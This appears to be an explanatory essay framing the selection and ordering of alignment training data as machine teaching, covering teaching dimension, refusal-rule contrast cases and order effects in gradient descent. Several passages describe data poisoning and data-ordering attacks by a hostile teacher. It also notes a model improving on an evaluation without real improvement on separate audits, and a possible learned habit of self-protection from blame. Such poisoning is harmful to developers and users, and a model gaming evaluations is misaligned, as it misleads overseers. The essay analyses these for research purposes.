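# Choosing and ordering alignment data as a machine teaching problem

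## What is machine teaching, and how does alignment training fit it?

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose training data for a learning algorithm when whoever chooses the data already knows what the algorithm should learn. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defined it as finding an optimal training set for a given algorithm and target model. This is the inverse of ordinary machine learning, which starts from data and looks for a model.

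Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar problem. They want a model to have certain values and habits, but they cannot write these into it directly. Instead, they write and select alignment data: documents, demonstrations and comparisons between responses that shape how the model behaves when it trains on them.

In machine teaching, the *teacher* is whoever chooses training data to produce a particular model or behaviour, called the *target*. The teacher can be a developer, or an attacker who slips documents into the developer's collection. The *learner* is the training algorithm that turns data into a model, together with the starting weights, the numbers inside the model before training begins. A *teaching set* is a set of examples that leads a given learner to the target.

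### Two examples in place of a thousand

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) begins with a very simple learning problem, in which a learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. Numbers below the threshold are labeled "negative" and all others are labeled "positive". The learner sees some numbers with their correct labels and may choose any threshold that agrees with all of them. How many examples does it need to get within 0.001 of the true threshold?

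If the examples are random, the learner needs about 1,000. With $n$ random numbers, the average gap between neighbours is $1/n$, and the learner knows only that the threshold lies in the gap between the highest negative and the lowest positive. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

An active learner, which chooses which numbers to have labeled, needs about 10 labels. It queries 0.5, discards the half of the line where the threshold cannot be, queries the middle of what remains, and so on. Each label halves the range of possible thresholds, so the error shrinks as $1/2^n$ with $n$ labels, and 10 labels reduce it to about 1/1,024.

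A teacher needs only two examples. Suppose the threshold is 0.3. The teacher shows 0.2995 labeled "negative" and 0.3005 labeled "positive", and every threshold consistent with both examples is within 0.001 of the true one. To reduce the error to one millionth, the teacher moves the two numbers closer together and still needs only two examples.

The learner in this last case is no more capable than the one that needed a thousand random examples. It needs only two because the teacher knows the answer. The pair is also very unrepresentative, since a random sample would hardly ever consist of just two such numbers. Most statistical guarantees about learning assume that training examples are drawn independently from the same source as the cases the model will later be used on, and a teacher who selects a teaching set deliberately breaks that assumption.

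In machine teaching, the teacher already knows what the learner should learn, but often can convey it only through examples. Zhu and colleagues give the case of a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock and cannot transfer that ability directly to a student, but can choose which rocks to show. They also compare teaching to sending a coded message, where the target is the message, the teaching set is the code, and the learner is a fixed decoder. Zhu's earlier *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) called such a teacher "almost omnipotent". The teacher knows the target and how the learner will respond to any data, but can act only through examples.

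### The teacher's optimisation problem

In its general form, Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's problem as

$$\min_{D,\,\hat\theta}\ \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta) + \eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = \text{MachineLearning}(D).$$

Here $D$ is the dataset and $\hat\theta$ is the model trained on it. Teaching risk measures how far that model falls short of what the teacher wanted. It can be the distance between the model's parameters and the target's, or the model's error rate on a test, which doesn't require specifying the target as parameters. Teaching cost is the number of examples in the simplest version, or the effort of producing and absorbing them. The number $\eta$ sets how much risk the teacher will accept to lower the teaching cost. The teacher can also set a limit on either risk or cost and minimize the other.

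The condition after "subject to" makes this a two-level problem. The teacher picks the data, but the learner then solves its own problem, and the teacher must accept the result. Except in a few cases with simple formulas, the sure way to score a candidate dataset is to train on it, and a pool of just 100 documents has about $10^{30}$ subsets. Even simple versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the cases grow.

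The same condition explains why the teacher must know the learner. Suppose the learner fits a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, and the target slope is 1. If it uses ordinary least squares, the single example $x=1, y=1$ is enough. Ridge regression, a common variant, adds a penalty $\lambda\theta^2$ that pulls the slope towards zero, so one example gives $\hat\theta = xy/(x^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the same example gives a slope of 1/2. To get a slope of 1, the teacher has to show a point off the target line, such as $x=1, y=2$. If the teacher believes $\lambda$ is 1 but it is actually 2, this new example gives a slope of 2/3.

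### How teaching problems differ

In *batch* teaching, the learner receives the whole dataset at once, and its order makes no difference. In *sequential* teaching, the learner updates as it goes, so the teacher chooses the order too. Neural networks train by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each small group of examples, so they are sequential learners. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) criticizes earlier work for ignoring this, arguing that a teacher usually cares how fast such a learner reaches the target.

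A teacher may be free to invent examples or may have to select them from a fixed collection. Selecting from a collection is called *pool-based teaching*, and it suits cases where the examples have to be real documents or photographs. Teachers also differ in whether they must label examples truthfully. In the ridge example, the teacher gave a false $y$ to cancel the learner's bias, which let the learner reach the true target. With truthful labels, the teacher could bring the learner's slope as close to 1 as desired by choosing a large enough $x$, but the slope would never be exactly 1.

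A teacher may know the learner's full algorithm and all its settings, or may only be able to supply data, look at the result and try again. In between, a teacher can probe the learner, for instance by asking it for a prediction and inferring an unknown setting from the answer. Rough knowledge of the learner helps less than the threshold example might suggest. In the talk that accompanied the 2015 paper, Zhu reported an experiment in which people learned a threshold of this kind. Those who trained on examples optimised for a simple model of human memory scored 72.5% on a test, against 69.8% for those who saw random examples. The difference was statistically significant, but far smaller than the gap between needing two examples and needing a thousand.

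One dataset may also have to teach several learners. Generally, no single dataset teaches all of them perfectly, so the teacher chooses the one with the best worst-case or average result across the learners.

The mathematics of machine teaching is the same whether the teacher is friendly or hostile. An attacker who sends crafted emails to shift a spam filter's threshold is solving the teacher's problem with a target that the filter's owner would reject. This is called data poisoning, which means supplying or altering training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Singla and Zhu, 2017), the slides for a workshop talk, includes a mock dictionary entry for "teaching" that starts with "controlling" and ends with "poisoning".

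### How a language model is trained

Developers train a language model in stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes how each stage starts from the checkpoint (the saved weights) that the previous one produced. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, over an enormous body of text. Midtraining continues this on a smaller set of chosen documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate given responses to prompts. Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and training reinforces the ones that score well.

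The amount of data falls steeply from stage to stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists the amounts for an open model with 16 billion weights: 7.1 trillion tokens for pretraining, about 100 billion tokens for midtraining, about 2.9 million examples for SFT, 150,000 preference pairs, and 29,800 prompts for reinforcement learning.

Much of this is pool-based teaching under another name. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published both the "pools" of source text they gathered and the "mixes" they trained on. For midtraining, they drew a mix of 100 billion tokens from a pool of 2 trillion.

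Liu and colleagues went further and used the learner's mistakes to guide selection. Near the end of SFT, they ran their model on test questions and had a second model diagnose each wrong answer and describe what training data would help. A third, larger model turned the diagnoses into search queries, and the examples these retrieved from the pool filled most of a 512,000-example budget. The average score over eleven benchmarks was 74.4, compared with 72.9 for random selection on the same budget. In machine teaching terms, the teacher had a fixed budget and a learner it could probe. The gain is modest, and the method is a heuristic that doesn't guarantee the best possible selection.

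That exercise aimed at mathematics and code. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic teaches values to its Claude models. As the teacher, Anthropic invents most of the examples. It generates documents about the conduct it wants, including stories in which AI systems behave well. It adds SFT transcripts that show good answers to difficult questions, and then a varied set of reinforcement learning tasks.

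The parts of the teaching problem line up with alignment training as follows.

| Part | Threshold example | Alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Someone who knows the threshold | The developer, or an attacker who supplies data |
| Learner | Any rule that agrees with the labels | The training algorithm and the checkpoint it starts from |
| Target | The number 0.3 | Conduct that the developer has described in words |
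| Teaching set | Two labelled numbers | Documents, demonstrations and preference pairs that produce this conduct |
| Teaching risk | Distance from 0.3 | Rate of unwanted behaviour in tests |
| Teaching cost | Number of examples | Tokens, computing time, and the work of writing and checking |

Alignment training also faces the problem of many learners, because developers reuse each other's data. Liu and colleagues took their preference pairs from the Olmo 3 release. Their model sends each token to a few of 64 specialised subnetworks, and DPO at first made it less accurate. The same recipe did not reduce the accuracy of a conventional network. They kept the data and avoided the problem by changing the learner, switching off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks.

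### Where the fit is loose

No developer can write down the weights it wants. Anthropic's target is a long prose document, *Claude’s Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect to be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory" in places. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, also describes wanted behaviour publicly, arranged around five values. Machine teaching theory allows for targets like these. Zhu and colleagues discuss a teacher who can recognise the right behaviour but cannot express it as parameters, and their teaching risk can be a test score. A description in words even makes teaching easier in one way, since many different settings of the weights might satisfy it. But the result then depends on how well the test measures the wanted behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on ethical dilemmas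 closely resembling those in their evaluation, misconduct on the evaluation fell, but separate audits that the training had not imitated showed no such improvement.

The second difficulty is knowing the learner. Zhu and colleagues count a gradient-descent learner as fully known when the teacher has the starting weights, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the learning rate. A developer has all three but can't work out the result without running the training, so in practice the learner is close to a black box. Kutasov and colleagues were surprised to find that adding descriptions of irrelevant software tools to some training tasks made the model behave substantially better in tests where it acted on its own. Askell and colleagues warn that training can also have harmful side effects. A model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this does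 the user no good, might pick up a general habit of protecting itself from blame.

Lastly, a language model has already learned a great deal from trillions of tokens of human writing before alignment training starts. The learner in the threshold example, by contrast, has no preference among positions on the line until the labels rule some out. Kutasov and colleagues think that when the alignment data don't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including from science fiction.

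Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* how much the starting point can matter. They midtrained one copy of a small model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. Both copies then went through identical SFT on conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy midtrained on affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the copy midtrained on American things took more pro-American positions on political questions. Because a learner includes its starting weights, these were two learners given one dataset, much like the two ridge learners with different values of $\lambda$. A developer who controls midtraining can choose which learner to train on the demonstrations, while one who fine-tunes somebody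 else's model has to work with the weights that earlier training produced.

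## How few examples can fix a target?

In the threshold example, two well-placed numbers were enough to teach a rule that would otherwise have taken about a thousand random ones. We can extend this to other kinds of rule using the *version space*, the set of all rules consistent with the examples seen so far. Each new example removes the rules that would have labelled it differently, and a teaching set removes every rule except the target. The *teaching dimension* of a target is the size of its smallest teaching set. Goldman and Kearns, in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, defined the teaching dimension of a whole class of rules as the minimum number of examples a teacher must reveal to identify any target in the class, so it is set by the target that needs the most examples.

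*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates the definition with thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Teaching a threshold of 9 takes two examples, 8 labelled negative and 9 labelled positive. Teaching a threshold of 11, which makes all ten numbers negative, takes only one, because 10 labelled negative excludes every other threshold. If the threshold can be any real number, no finite set is enough, because other thresholds always fit between the closest examples on either side of the target. The earlier set needed only two examples because it allowed an error of 0.001.

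### Four rules for refusing a request

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse some requests, and the training could produce any of four rules. The model might refuse whenever a request names a dangerous thing, whenever it states harmful intent, whenever it does either, or only when it does both.

| Request | Dangerous thing | Harmful intent | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How long should I boil an egg?" | answer | answer | answer | answer |
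| "How can I poison my neighbour with antifreeze?" | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| "Is antifreeze poisonous to dogs?" | refuse | answer | refuse | answer |
| "How can I scare my neighbour into moving away?" | answer | refuse | refuse | answer |

All four rules agree on each of the first two requests, so the developer could correctly label 100,000 requests of these two kinds and still have all four rules in the version space.

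The last two requests are contrast cases, each with one feature but not the other. Labeling either one eliminates two of the four rules, so one of these labels is never enough to identify the rule. Labeling both gives four possible pairs of labels, and each pair fits exactly one rule. Every rule therefore has a teaching dimension of 2.

Now suppose the developer samples requests at random, and each of the two kinds of contrast case makes up 1% of them. Since 2% of draws are contrast cases, the first one takes 50 draws on average. The other kind takes another 100 on average, for a total of 150. After 150 draws there is still a 39% chance that at least one kind is missing, and a developer who wants to be 99% sure of having both needs about 530 draws. If the pool contains no contrast cases, drawing more requests from it doesn't help.

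These counts depend on which rules are possible. Suppose training could also produce a model that refuses everything or one that answers everything. "Refuse if either" and "refuse everything" agree on both contrast cases, so the developer now also needs the egg question to teach "refuse if either". Teaching "refuse only if both" likewise requires the poisoning request, to exclude "answer everything". Each rule now needs one of the easy requests that were useless before, so both have a teaching dimension of 3.

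Some classes contain one rule that is far harder to teach than the rest. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) considers a class in which each rule picks out a single item from a list of $n$, plus one rule that picks out nothing. Applied to refusals, the model refuses either one particular request or none. Any of the single-request rules can be taught with one example, the refused request labelled "refuse". But "refuse nothing" takes all $n$ examples, because any request the teacher leaves out could still be the one the model refuses.

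### Learners that settle on one model

A version-space learner keeps every rule consistent with the examples, but most training algorithms return a single model. A teacher who knows how the algorithm chooses that model can use that knowledge.

A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) separates two groups of points with the flat boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest points. Zhu and colleagues show that two points can teach it any such boundary, in any number of dimensions. The teacher places one point on each side, so that the boundary cuts the line between them in half at a right angle. Many other boundaries would separate the same two points, but the SVM returns this one because it lies farthest from both.

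Liu and Zhu worked out the teaching dimension for learners that also pay a penalty for large weights. Such a learner minimises its total error on the examples plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\lambda$, the regularisation weight, sets the strength of the penalty. For a target $\theta^*$ other than zero, and a model with no constant term, the smallest teaching sets have these sizes:

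| Learner | To teach the exact weights | To teach only the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | does not apply |
| SVM with penalty | $\lambda\|\theta^*\|^2$, rounded up | 1 |
| Logistic regression | $\lambda\|\theta^*\|^2/0.2785$, rounded up | 1 |

If $\lambda\|\theta^*\|^2$ is 10, for instance, ridge regression needs one example, the SVM needs 10 and logistic regression needs 36. None of these numbers depends directly on how many weights the model has.

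The logistic figure comes from a short argument. Logistic regression assigns probabilities to two labels, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and its loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-t})$, where $t = y\,x\cdot\theta$ measures how firmly the model gives the correct label. At the weights the learner settles on, the pull of the examples exactly balances the pull of the penalty. Writing that balance at $\theta^*$, and taking its product with $\theta^*$, gives

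$$\lambda\|\theta^*\|^2 = \sum_i \frac{t_i}{1+e^{t_i}}.$$

Each term on the right is at most 0.2785, reached when $t$ is about 1.28, so the teacher has to supply enough examples for the terms to add up to $\lambda\|\theta^*\|^2$. An example that the model already labels very confidently contributes almost nothing, and one close to the boundary contributes little because $t$ is small. Ridge regression has no such limit on what one example can contribute, because its squared error grows without limit as the teacher moves $y$ further from the prediction.

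Liu and Zhu's optimal teaching sets for the SVM and logistic regression consist of identical copies of one example. Repetition can help when a learner balances examples against a penalty, because each copy gives the examples more weight. It doesn't help a version-space learner, since a second copy rules out no more hypotheses than the first.

The last column is closer to a developer's position, because any weights that give the right labels are acceptable there. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, so the teacher needs just one example, or two if the model has a constant term.

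### Learners that expect to be taught

So far the learner has treated its examples as ordinary data. In the class that includes "refuse nothing", a learner that knew its teacher was helpful could need fewer examples. If the target refused some request, the teacher would have shown it, so a single example labelled "answer" would suggest that the target refuses nothing.

Zilles and colleagues turned this reasoning into *recursive teaching*. The teacher and the learner first set aside the rules with the lowest teaching dimension. They then recalculate teaching dimensions among the rules that remain, and repeat until none are left. The *recursive teaching dimension* is the largest number of examples that any rule needs when it is set aside. In the class with "refuse nothing", the single-request rules go first, at one example each. "Refuse nothing" is then the only rule left and needs no examples,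 so the recursive teaching dimension is 1, compared with an ordinary teaching dimension of $n$.

In a more striking case from the same paper, the rules require some of $m$ yes-or-no features to have particular values. Given the positive examples 0100 and 0111, most people would guess that the rule requires the first feature to be 0 and the second to be 1, because a helpful teacher would have varied anything that didn't matter. Zilles and colleagues show that learners who reason about their teacher this way need only two examples for any such rule, whatever $m$ is, while the ordinary teaching dimension of the class is $2^m$.

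In *preference-based teaching*, which is more general, the teacher and the learner share a ranking of the rules, and the learner returns the highest-ranked rule that fits the examples. The teacher therefore only has to exclude the rules ranked above the target. Suppose a learner ranks the four refusal rules in the order of the table, with "dangerous thing" first. That rule needs no examples. "Harmful intent" needs one, the antifreeze question about dogs, labelled "answer", and the last two rules need two each. If the developer supplies only easy requests, this learner will return "dangerous thing", whichever rule the developer had in mind.

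Once the teacher and learner can make assumptions about each other, they could also cheat by numbering all the rules and possible examples in advance and agreeing that the seventh example stands for the seventh rule. Every class with enough examples to give each rule its own would then have a teaching dimension of 1, which would not measure how hard the rules are to learn. Researchers call this collusion, or a coding trick. The agreement may also be impossible in practice because, as Zilles and colleagues point out, a human teacher may not represent a rule the way the machine does.

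The usual safeguard against collusion is a condition Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. The teacher's examples must be true of the target, and the learner must still return the target after seeing any additional true examples. This prevents the teacher from encoding a message in what the set leaves out. Recursive and preference-based teaching both meet the condition, though Zhu and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a definition of collusion.

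Even this condition allows more than an ordinary training algorithm can use. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, study *non-clashing teaching*, which needs the fewest examples of any batch method that satisfies it. The only requirement is that no two rules are both consistent with their two teaching sets combined. They prove that one example per rule is always enough for a class of up to five rules, so it must be enough for the four refusal rules. One scheme that works is:

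- the dog question labelled "refuse" stands for "dangerous thing";
- the dog question labelled "answer" stands for "harmful intent";
- the scaring request labelled "refuse" stands for "either";
- the scaring request labelled "answer" stands for "both".

Every example fits its rule, and adding more examples that fit it never misleads the learner. But each example alone fits two rules, and the learner can choose between them only because it knows the scheme. Nobody has built such a scheme into the algorithms that train language models, so developers using those algorithms should include both contrast cases.

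### Does easy learning mean easy teaching?

The *VC dimension* of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the standard measure of how hard the class is to learn from random data. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The four refusal rules label the two contrast cases in all four possible ways, so their VC dimension is 2. If a class has VC dimension $d$, a learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ random examples to bring its error down to $\varepsilon$.

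The ordinary teaching dimension has no general relationship to the VC dimension. The class that includes "refuse nothing" has a VC dimension of only 1 but a teaching dimension of $n$. Flat boundaries in $d$ dimensions have a VC dimension of $d+1$, but a hard-margin SVM needs only two points to learn one, however large $d$ is.

The recursive teaching dimension is more closely related to the VC dimension, $d$. It can be far smaller than $d$, but $d$ limits how large it can be. Chen, Cheng and Tang (2016), in *On the Recursive Teaching Dimension of VC Classes*, proved the first upper limit that depends only on $d$. Their limit is $d\,2^{d+1}$, or 20,480 examples when $d=10$. A year later, Hu, Wu, Li and Wang reduced it to a constant times $d^2$. The same limit holds for preference-based teaching, which never needs more examples than recursive teaching.

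Simon and Zilles (2015) asked in *Open Problem* whether a constant times $d$ would be enough. They noted that the recursive teaching dimension is exactly $d$ for finite "maximum" classes, which contain as many rules as their VC dimension permits. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) still described the linear limit as a conjecture. The question appears to remain open, since *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, a November 2026 paper by Cai, Gupta and colleagues, cites the quadratic result as the known bound. According to Khazaliya and Kuske, it is also unknown whether the non-clashing teaching dimension can exceed the VC dimension.

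A related problem is *sample compression*, in which one party receives a labelled dataset and passes on a few of its examples, perhaps with a short note. A second party must then recover the label of every example in the original dataset. Suppose the positive points are those inside an upright rectangle. The leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive points are then enough, because the smallest rectangle around those four labels everything correctly. For a general class, the best bound that depended only on $d$ had been exponential. Cai and colleagues proved that about $d^2\log^2 d$ examples are enough, up to a constant factor. A system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof autonomously. The conjecture that a constant times $d$ examples would be enough is open here too.

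Compression resembles pool-based teaching because the compressor must choose from examples that already exist. By this result, even a pool of a billion labelled requests contains a small subset that determines all the labels, as long as some rule of low VC dimension fits them. But in the proof, a purpose-built algorithm recovers the labels by rebuilding a list of candidate rules from the chosen examples and taking a weighted vote among them. The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training on the same subset would give the same labels.

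### When the teacher has the wrong learner, or several

In the ridge example, the point $(1,2)$ taught a slope of 2/3 instead of 1 because the teacher assumed the wrong regularisation weight. Zhu and colleagues add a remedy for a learner that knows which weight the teacher assumed. The learner can work out that $(1,2)$ was meant to teach a slope of 1 and replace it with $(1,3)$, which produces that slope. Standard training uses the data as given, without this correction.

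*Teaching a black-box learner*, by Dasgupta and colleagues, examines the worst case for a teacher who doesn't know which rules the learner is considering. In one construction, every example is a list of $k$ numbers that are either all positive or all negative, and the target rule separates the positive lists from the negative ones. The learner looks at only one position in the list and places a threshold there, but the teacher doesn't know which position.

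If the teacher knew which position the learner looks at, the two lists with values closest to zero at that position would be enough. For $k$ positions, Dasgupta and colleagues arranged $2k$ lists so that a different pair is closest at each position. If the teacher leaves out any list, a learner that looks at the position where that list is one of the closest two can misplace its threshold and get the list wrong. With 1,000 positions, the teacher has to label all 2,000 lists, although each possible learner needs only two of them.

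The teacher does much better by testing the learner as it goes. In Dasgupta and colleagues' method, the teacher gives the learner some examples, runs the resulting model on the whole pool, and raises the weight of each item the model gets wrong. When an item's weight passes a random limit set at the start, the teacher adds that item to the training set, so the items most likely to be added are those that successive models get wrong.

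If a teacher who knew the learner could teach the target with $t$ examples, this method needs on the order of $t \cdot \log|X| \cdot \log|H|$, where $|X|$ is the number of items in the pool and $|H|$ is the number of rules the learner might consider. For 2,000 items, 2,001 rules and $t=2$, the bound on the expected number of examples is about 300, for a procedure that succeeds at least 99% of the time. The procedure takes up to 24 rounds, and in each round the learner trains again and the teacher checks the entire pool. Instella-MoE's developers did something similar when they diagnosed their model's mistakes and retrieved examples to match, though without a guarantee. The guarantee requires a learner that always fits every example it has received, and a target among the rules it can represent.

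Testing helps less when one dataset has to teach several learners. Zhu, Liu and Lopes, in *No Learner Left Behind*, point out that no finite dataset teaches the same nonzero slope exactly to two ridge learners with different regularisation weights. The teacher has to accept some error, and the number of examples needed then depends on how far apart the weights are. Suppose the weights are 1 and 2, the target slope is 1, and no $x$ may be larger than 1. By their formula, bringing both learners within 0.01 of the target takes 49 examples, which can all be copies of a point at about $(1, 1.03)$. With that much data the penalties have little effect, and the two slopes come out at about 1.01 and 0.99.

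Adding more learners with weights between 1 and 2 would not increase the number of examples needed. But if the teacher could give each of the original two learners its own dataset, one example each would be enough: $(1,2)$ for the first and $(1,3)$ for the second. A company that publishes one alignment dataset for many models can't reduce the number of examples this way.

### Finding the smallest set

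A small teaching set can be hard to find even when one is known to exist. For a version-space learner, each example excludes some of the wrong rules, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together exclude all of them. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. If the teacher instead keeps choosing the example that excludes the most remaining wrong rules, the size of the resulting set is at most the size of the smallest one multiplied by roughly the logarithm of the number of rules.

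The cooperative versions are also hard to compute. *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (Manurangsi, 2023) shows that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, computing the recursive teaching dimension of a class given as a full table takes at least $n^{c\log n}$ time, where $n$ is the input size and $c$ is a constant. Trying every possibility is therefore close to the best available method. Khazaliya and Kuske studied classes built from networks that can be drawn without crossing lines, where each rule picks out one point and its neighbours. If the class contains such a rule for every point, two examples per rule are always enough under non-clashing teaching, but deciding whether one is enough is NP-hard.

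Finding the exact minimum is rarely worth this trouble for a developer. In the refusal example, two contrast cases are enough. Using 50 would take little more effort, but using none would be a serious mistake.

### What carries over to alignment data

The refusal example suggests a check that doesn't require any theorem about neural networks. The developer writes down the intended rule and the rules a model might plausibly learn instead, then counts the training examples on which they differ. If the count is zero, the data give no reason to expect the intended rule over the alternatives, however many examples there are. The check covers only the alternatives somebody has thought of.

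In alignment, too, the examples needed depend on the learner. In the cheese experiment by Li and colleagues, the fine-tuning conversations left two rules in the version space, and earlier midtraining determined which one ranked higher. A teaching set that works for one checkpoint may therefore fail for another.

These numerical limits don't carry over to language models. Large neural networks can fit almost any labels, including random ones. If the class contains every way of labelling $n$ inputs, the teaching dimension is $n$, because any input the teacher leaves out could have either label. Networks learn from far fewer examples than that, so training must favour some consistent rules over others. Preference-based teaching could use a ranking of those rules, but nobody can write one down for a language model. Training also doesn't guarantee that the model fits every example, and a single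 contrast case among 100,000 easy requests may have almost no effect on the weights. The results for logistic regression show that even a simple learner can need dozens of copies of one example. No formula gives the number for a language model, so a developer has to find it by experiment.

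## Why can the order of examples change what is learned?

A neural network trained by gradient descent starts each update from the weights the previous update produced, so each batch affects what the network learns from the next. Order makes no difference to a version-space learner, or to ridge regression and the SVM, which fit a whole dataset at once.

### Swapping two steps

Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights and $\alpha$ the step size, also called the learning rate. The gradient $g_1$ is the direction in which the loss on batch 1 rises fastest, so a step on batch 1 moves the weights to $\theta_0 - \alpha g_1$. At this new point, the gradient of batch 2 is no longer $g_2$. It has changed by about $-\alpha H_2 g_1$, where $H_2$ is the matrix of second derivatives of batch 2's loss, which records how that gradient changes as the weights move. After both steps the weights are

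$$\theta_{12} \approx \theta_0 - \alpha g_1 - \alpha g_2 + \alpha^2 H_2 g_1.$$

Taking batch 2 first gives the same expression with $H_1 g_2$ in the last term. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\theta_{12} - \theta_{21} \approx \alpha^2\,(H_2 g_1 - H_1 g_2).$$

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that for smooth losses, the error in this approximation is at most a constant times $\alpha^3$.

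Suppose a model with two weights predicts $w \cdot x$, and its loss is half the squared error. The weights start at $(0,0)$, and the step size is 0.5. Example 1 has $x=(1,0)$ and $y=1$, and example 2 has $x=(1,1)$ and $y=0$.

| Order | After one step | After two steps | Prediction on example 1 (should be 1) | Prediction on example 2 (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 then 2 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.25 | 0 |
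| 2 then 1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At the start the model already predicts 0 for example 2, so showing that example first changes nothing. Showing it after example 1 undoes half of what example 1 taught. With $g_1 = (-1, 0)$, $g_2 = (0,0)$ and $H_2 g_1 = (-1,-1)$, the formula gives the same difference between the two orders, $0.25 \times (-1,-1) = (-0.25,-0.25)$. The match is exact because the second derivatives of a squared error are constant.

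Here, the model does better on whichever example it saw last. If the two inputs had been at right angles, such as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the order would not have mattered, because each example would have changed a weight that does not affect the prediction for the other.

Over a longer run, every pair of batches adds a term of this kind. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the result of a full pass over $N$ batches as

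$$\theta_0 - \alpha\sum_{j} g_j + \alpha^2 \sum_{j}\sum_{k<j} H_j g_k,$$

plus smaller terms. Only the double sum depends on the order, and they show that an attacker who controls nothing except the order can use it to damage a model. Each term in it is small, but a thousand batches form 499,500 pairs.

Sweeney uses the two-step formula to predict which order will work better for a given target, by checking whether the difference points up or down the slope of the target's loss. On instruction data for language models, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time after one step on each dataset and 73.1% of the time after 20 steps on each, as the approximation became less accurate.

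The formula assumes plain gradient descent. Most developers use optimisers with momentum, which move the weights along a running average of recent gradients, so each batch affects the weights gradually over many steps. A follow-up paper, *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026), calculates the effect for AdamW, a standard optimiser with momentum. By the end of a 16-step window, the first batch has had 81.5% of its effect and the last batch only 10%. Swapping them changes the weights by an amount proportional to $\alpha$, which for small steps is much larger than $\alpha^2$. This result holds within a short window, and reshuffling the data from one window to the next can average out much of the change.

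### When the difference disappears

If the two-weight model keeps cycling through its examples, both orders converge to the same weights, $(1,-1)$. Each further pass shrinks the gap between the two resulting models by a quarter. After ten passes, one is at about $(0.94, -0.94)$ and the other at about $(0.96, -0.92)$. The weights $(1,-1)$ fit both examples exactly, so both gradients are zero there and no further step moves the model, in any order.

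When examples contradict each other, their order can still matter after many passes. Suppose a model with one weight is trained repeatedly on $x=1$ labelled 0 and $x=1$ labelled 1, with a step size of 0.5. The weight at the end of each pass settles at 2/3 if the example labelled 1 comes last, and at 1/3 if the example labelled 0 does. More passes don't close this gap, but smaller steps shrink it to about 0.005 with a step size of 0.01. Gradually lowering the step size towards zero can bring both orders to 1/2, the best compromise.

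In both cases the loss is *convex*, meaning it is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys. According to *The Order Is The Message* (2026), order doesn't affect the final solution when the loss is convex, but the loss of a neural network has many valleys, and order can affect which one training ends in. Two runs may differ very little after the first few batches. If that difference puts them on opposite sides of a ridge, they go down into different valleys, and later training may move them further apart.

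The order of examples doesn't always affect the final solution, even when several solutions exist. A linear model with more weights than examples has infinitely many exact solutions, but training from the same starting weights approaches the same one in either order. This is because every step moves the weights along one of the inputs, and only one exact solution can be reached this way. Neural networks don't have this restriction, because the direction in which an example moves the weights depends on their current values.

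The refusal data that left four rules in the version space illustrate how this could affect alignment. If a network can fit the data with any of several rules, the gradients vanish at all of them, so the data would not bring together two runs that had settled on different rules. The number of passes also matters, because the gap in the two-weight example is largest after one pass, and large text models usually train on too much data to go over it many times.

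### Choosing each example as the learner changes

A teacher who can watch the learner between steps can choose each example to suit its current weights. *Iterative Machine Teaching* analyses a teacher who knows both the target weights $w^*$ and the learner's current weights $w$. If an example has gradient $g$, a step on it changes the squared distance to the target by

$$\alpha^2\|g\|^2 - 2\alpha\,(w - w^*)\cdot g.$$

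The size of the gradient, $\|g\|^2$, measures the example's *difficulty* for the learner at that moment. The product $(w-w^*)\cdot g$ measures its *usefulness*, meaning how well the step lines up with the direction the learner needs to go. At each step the teacher shows the example that makes the whole expression as negative as possible.

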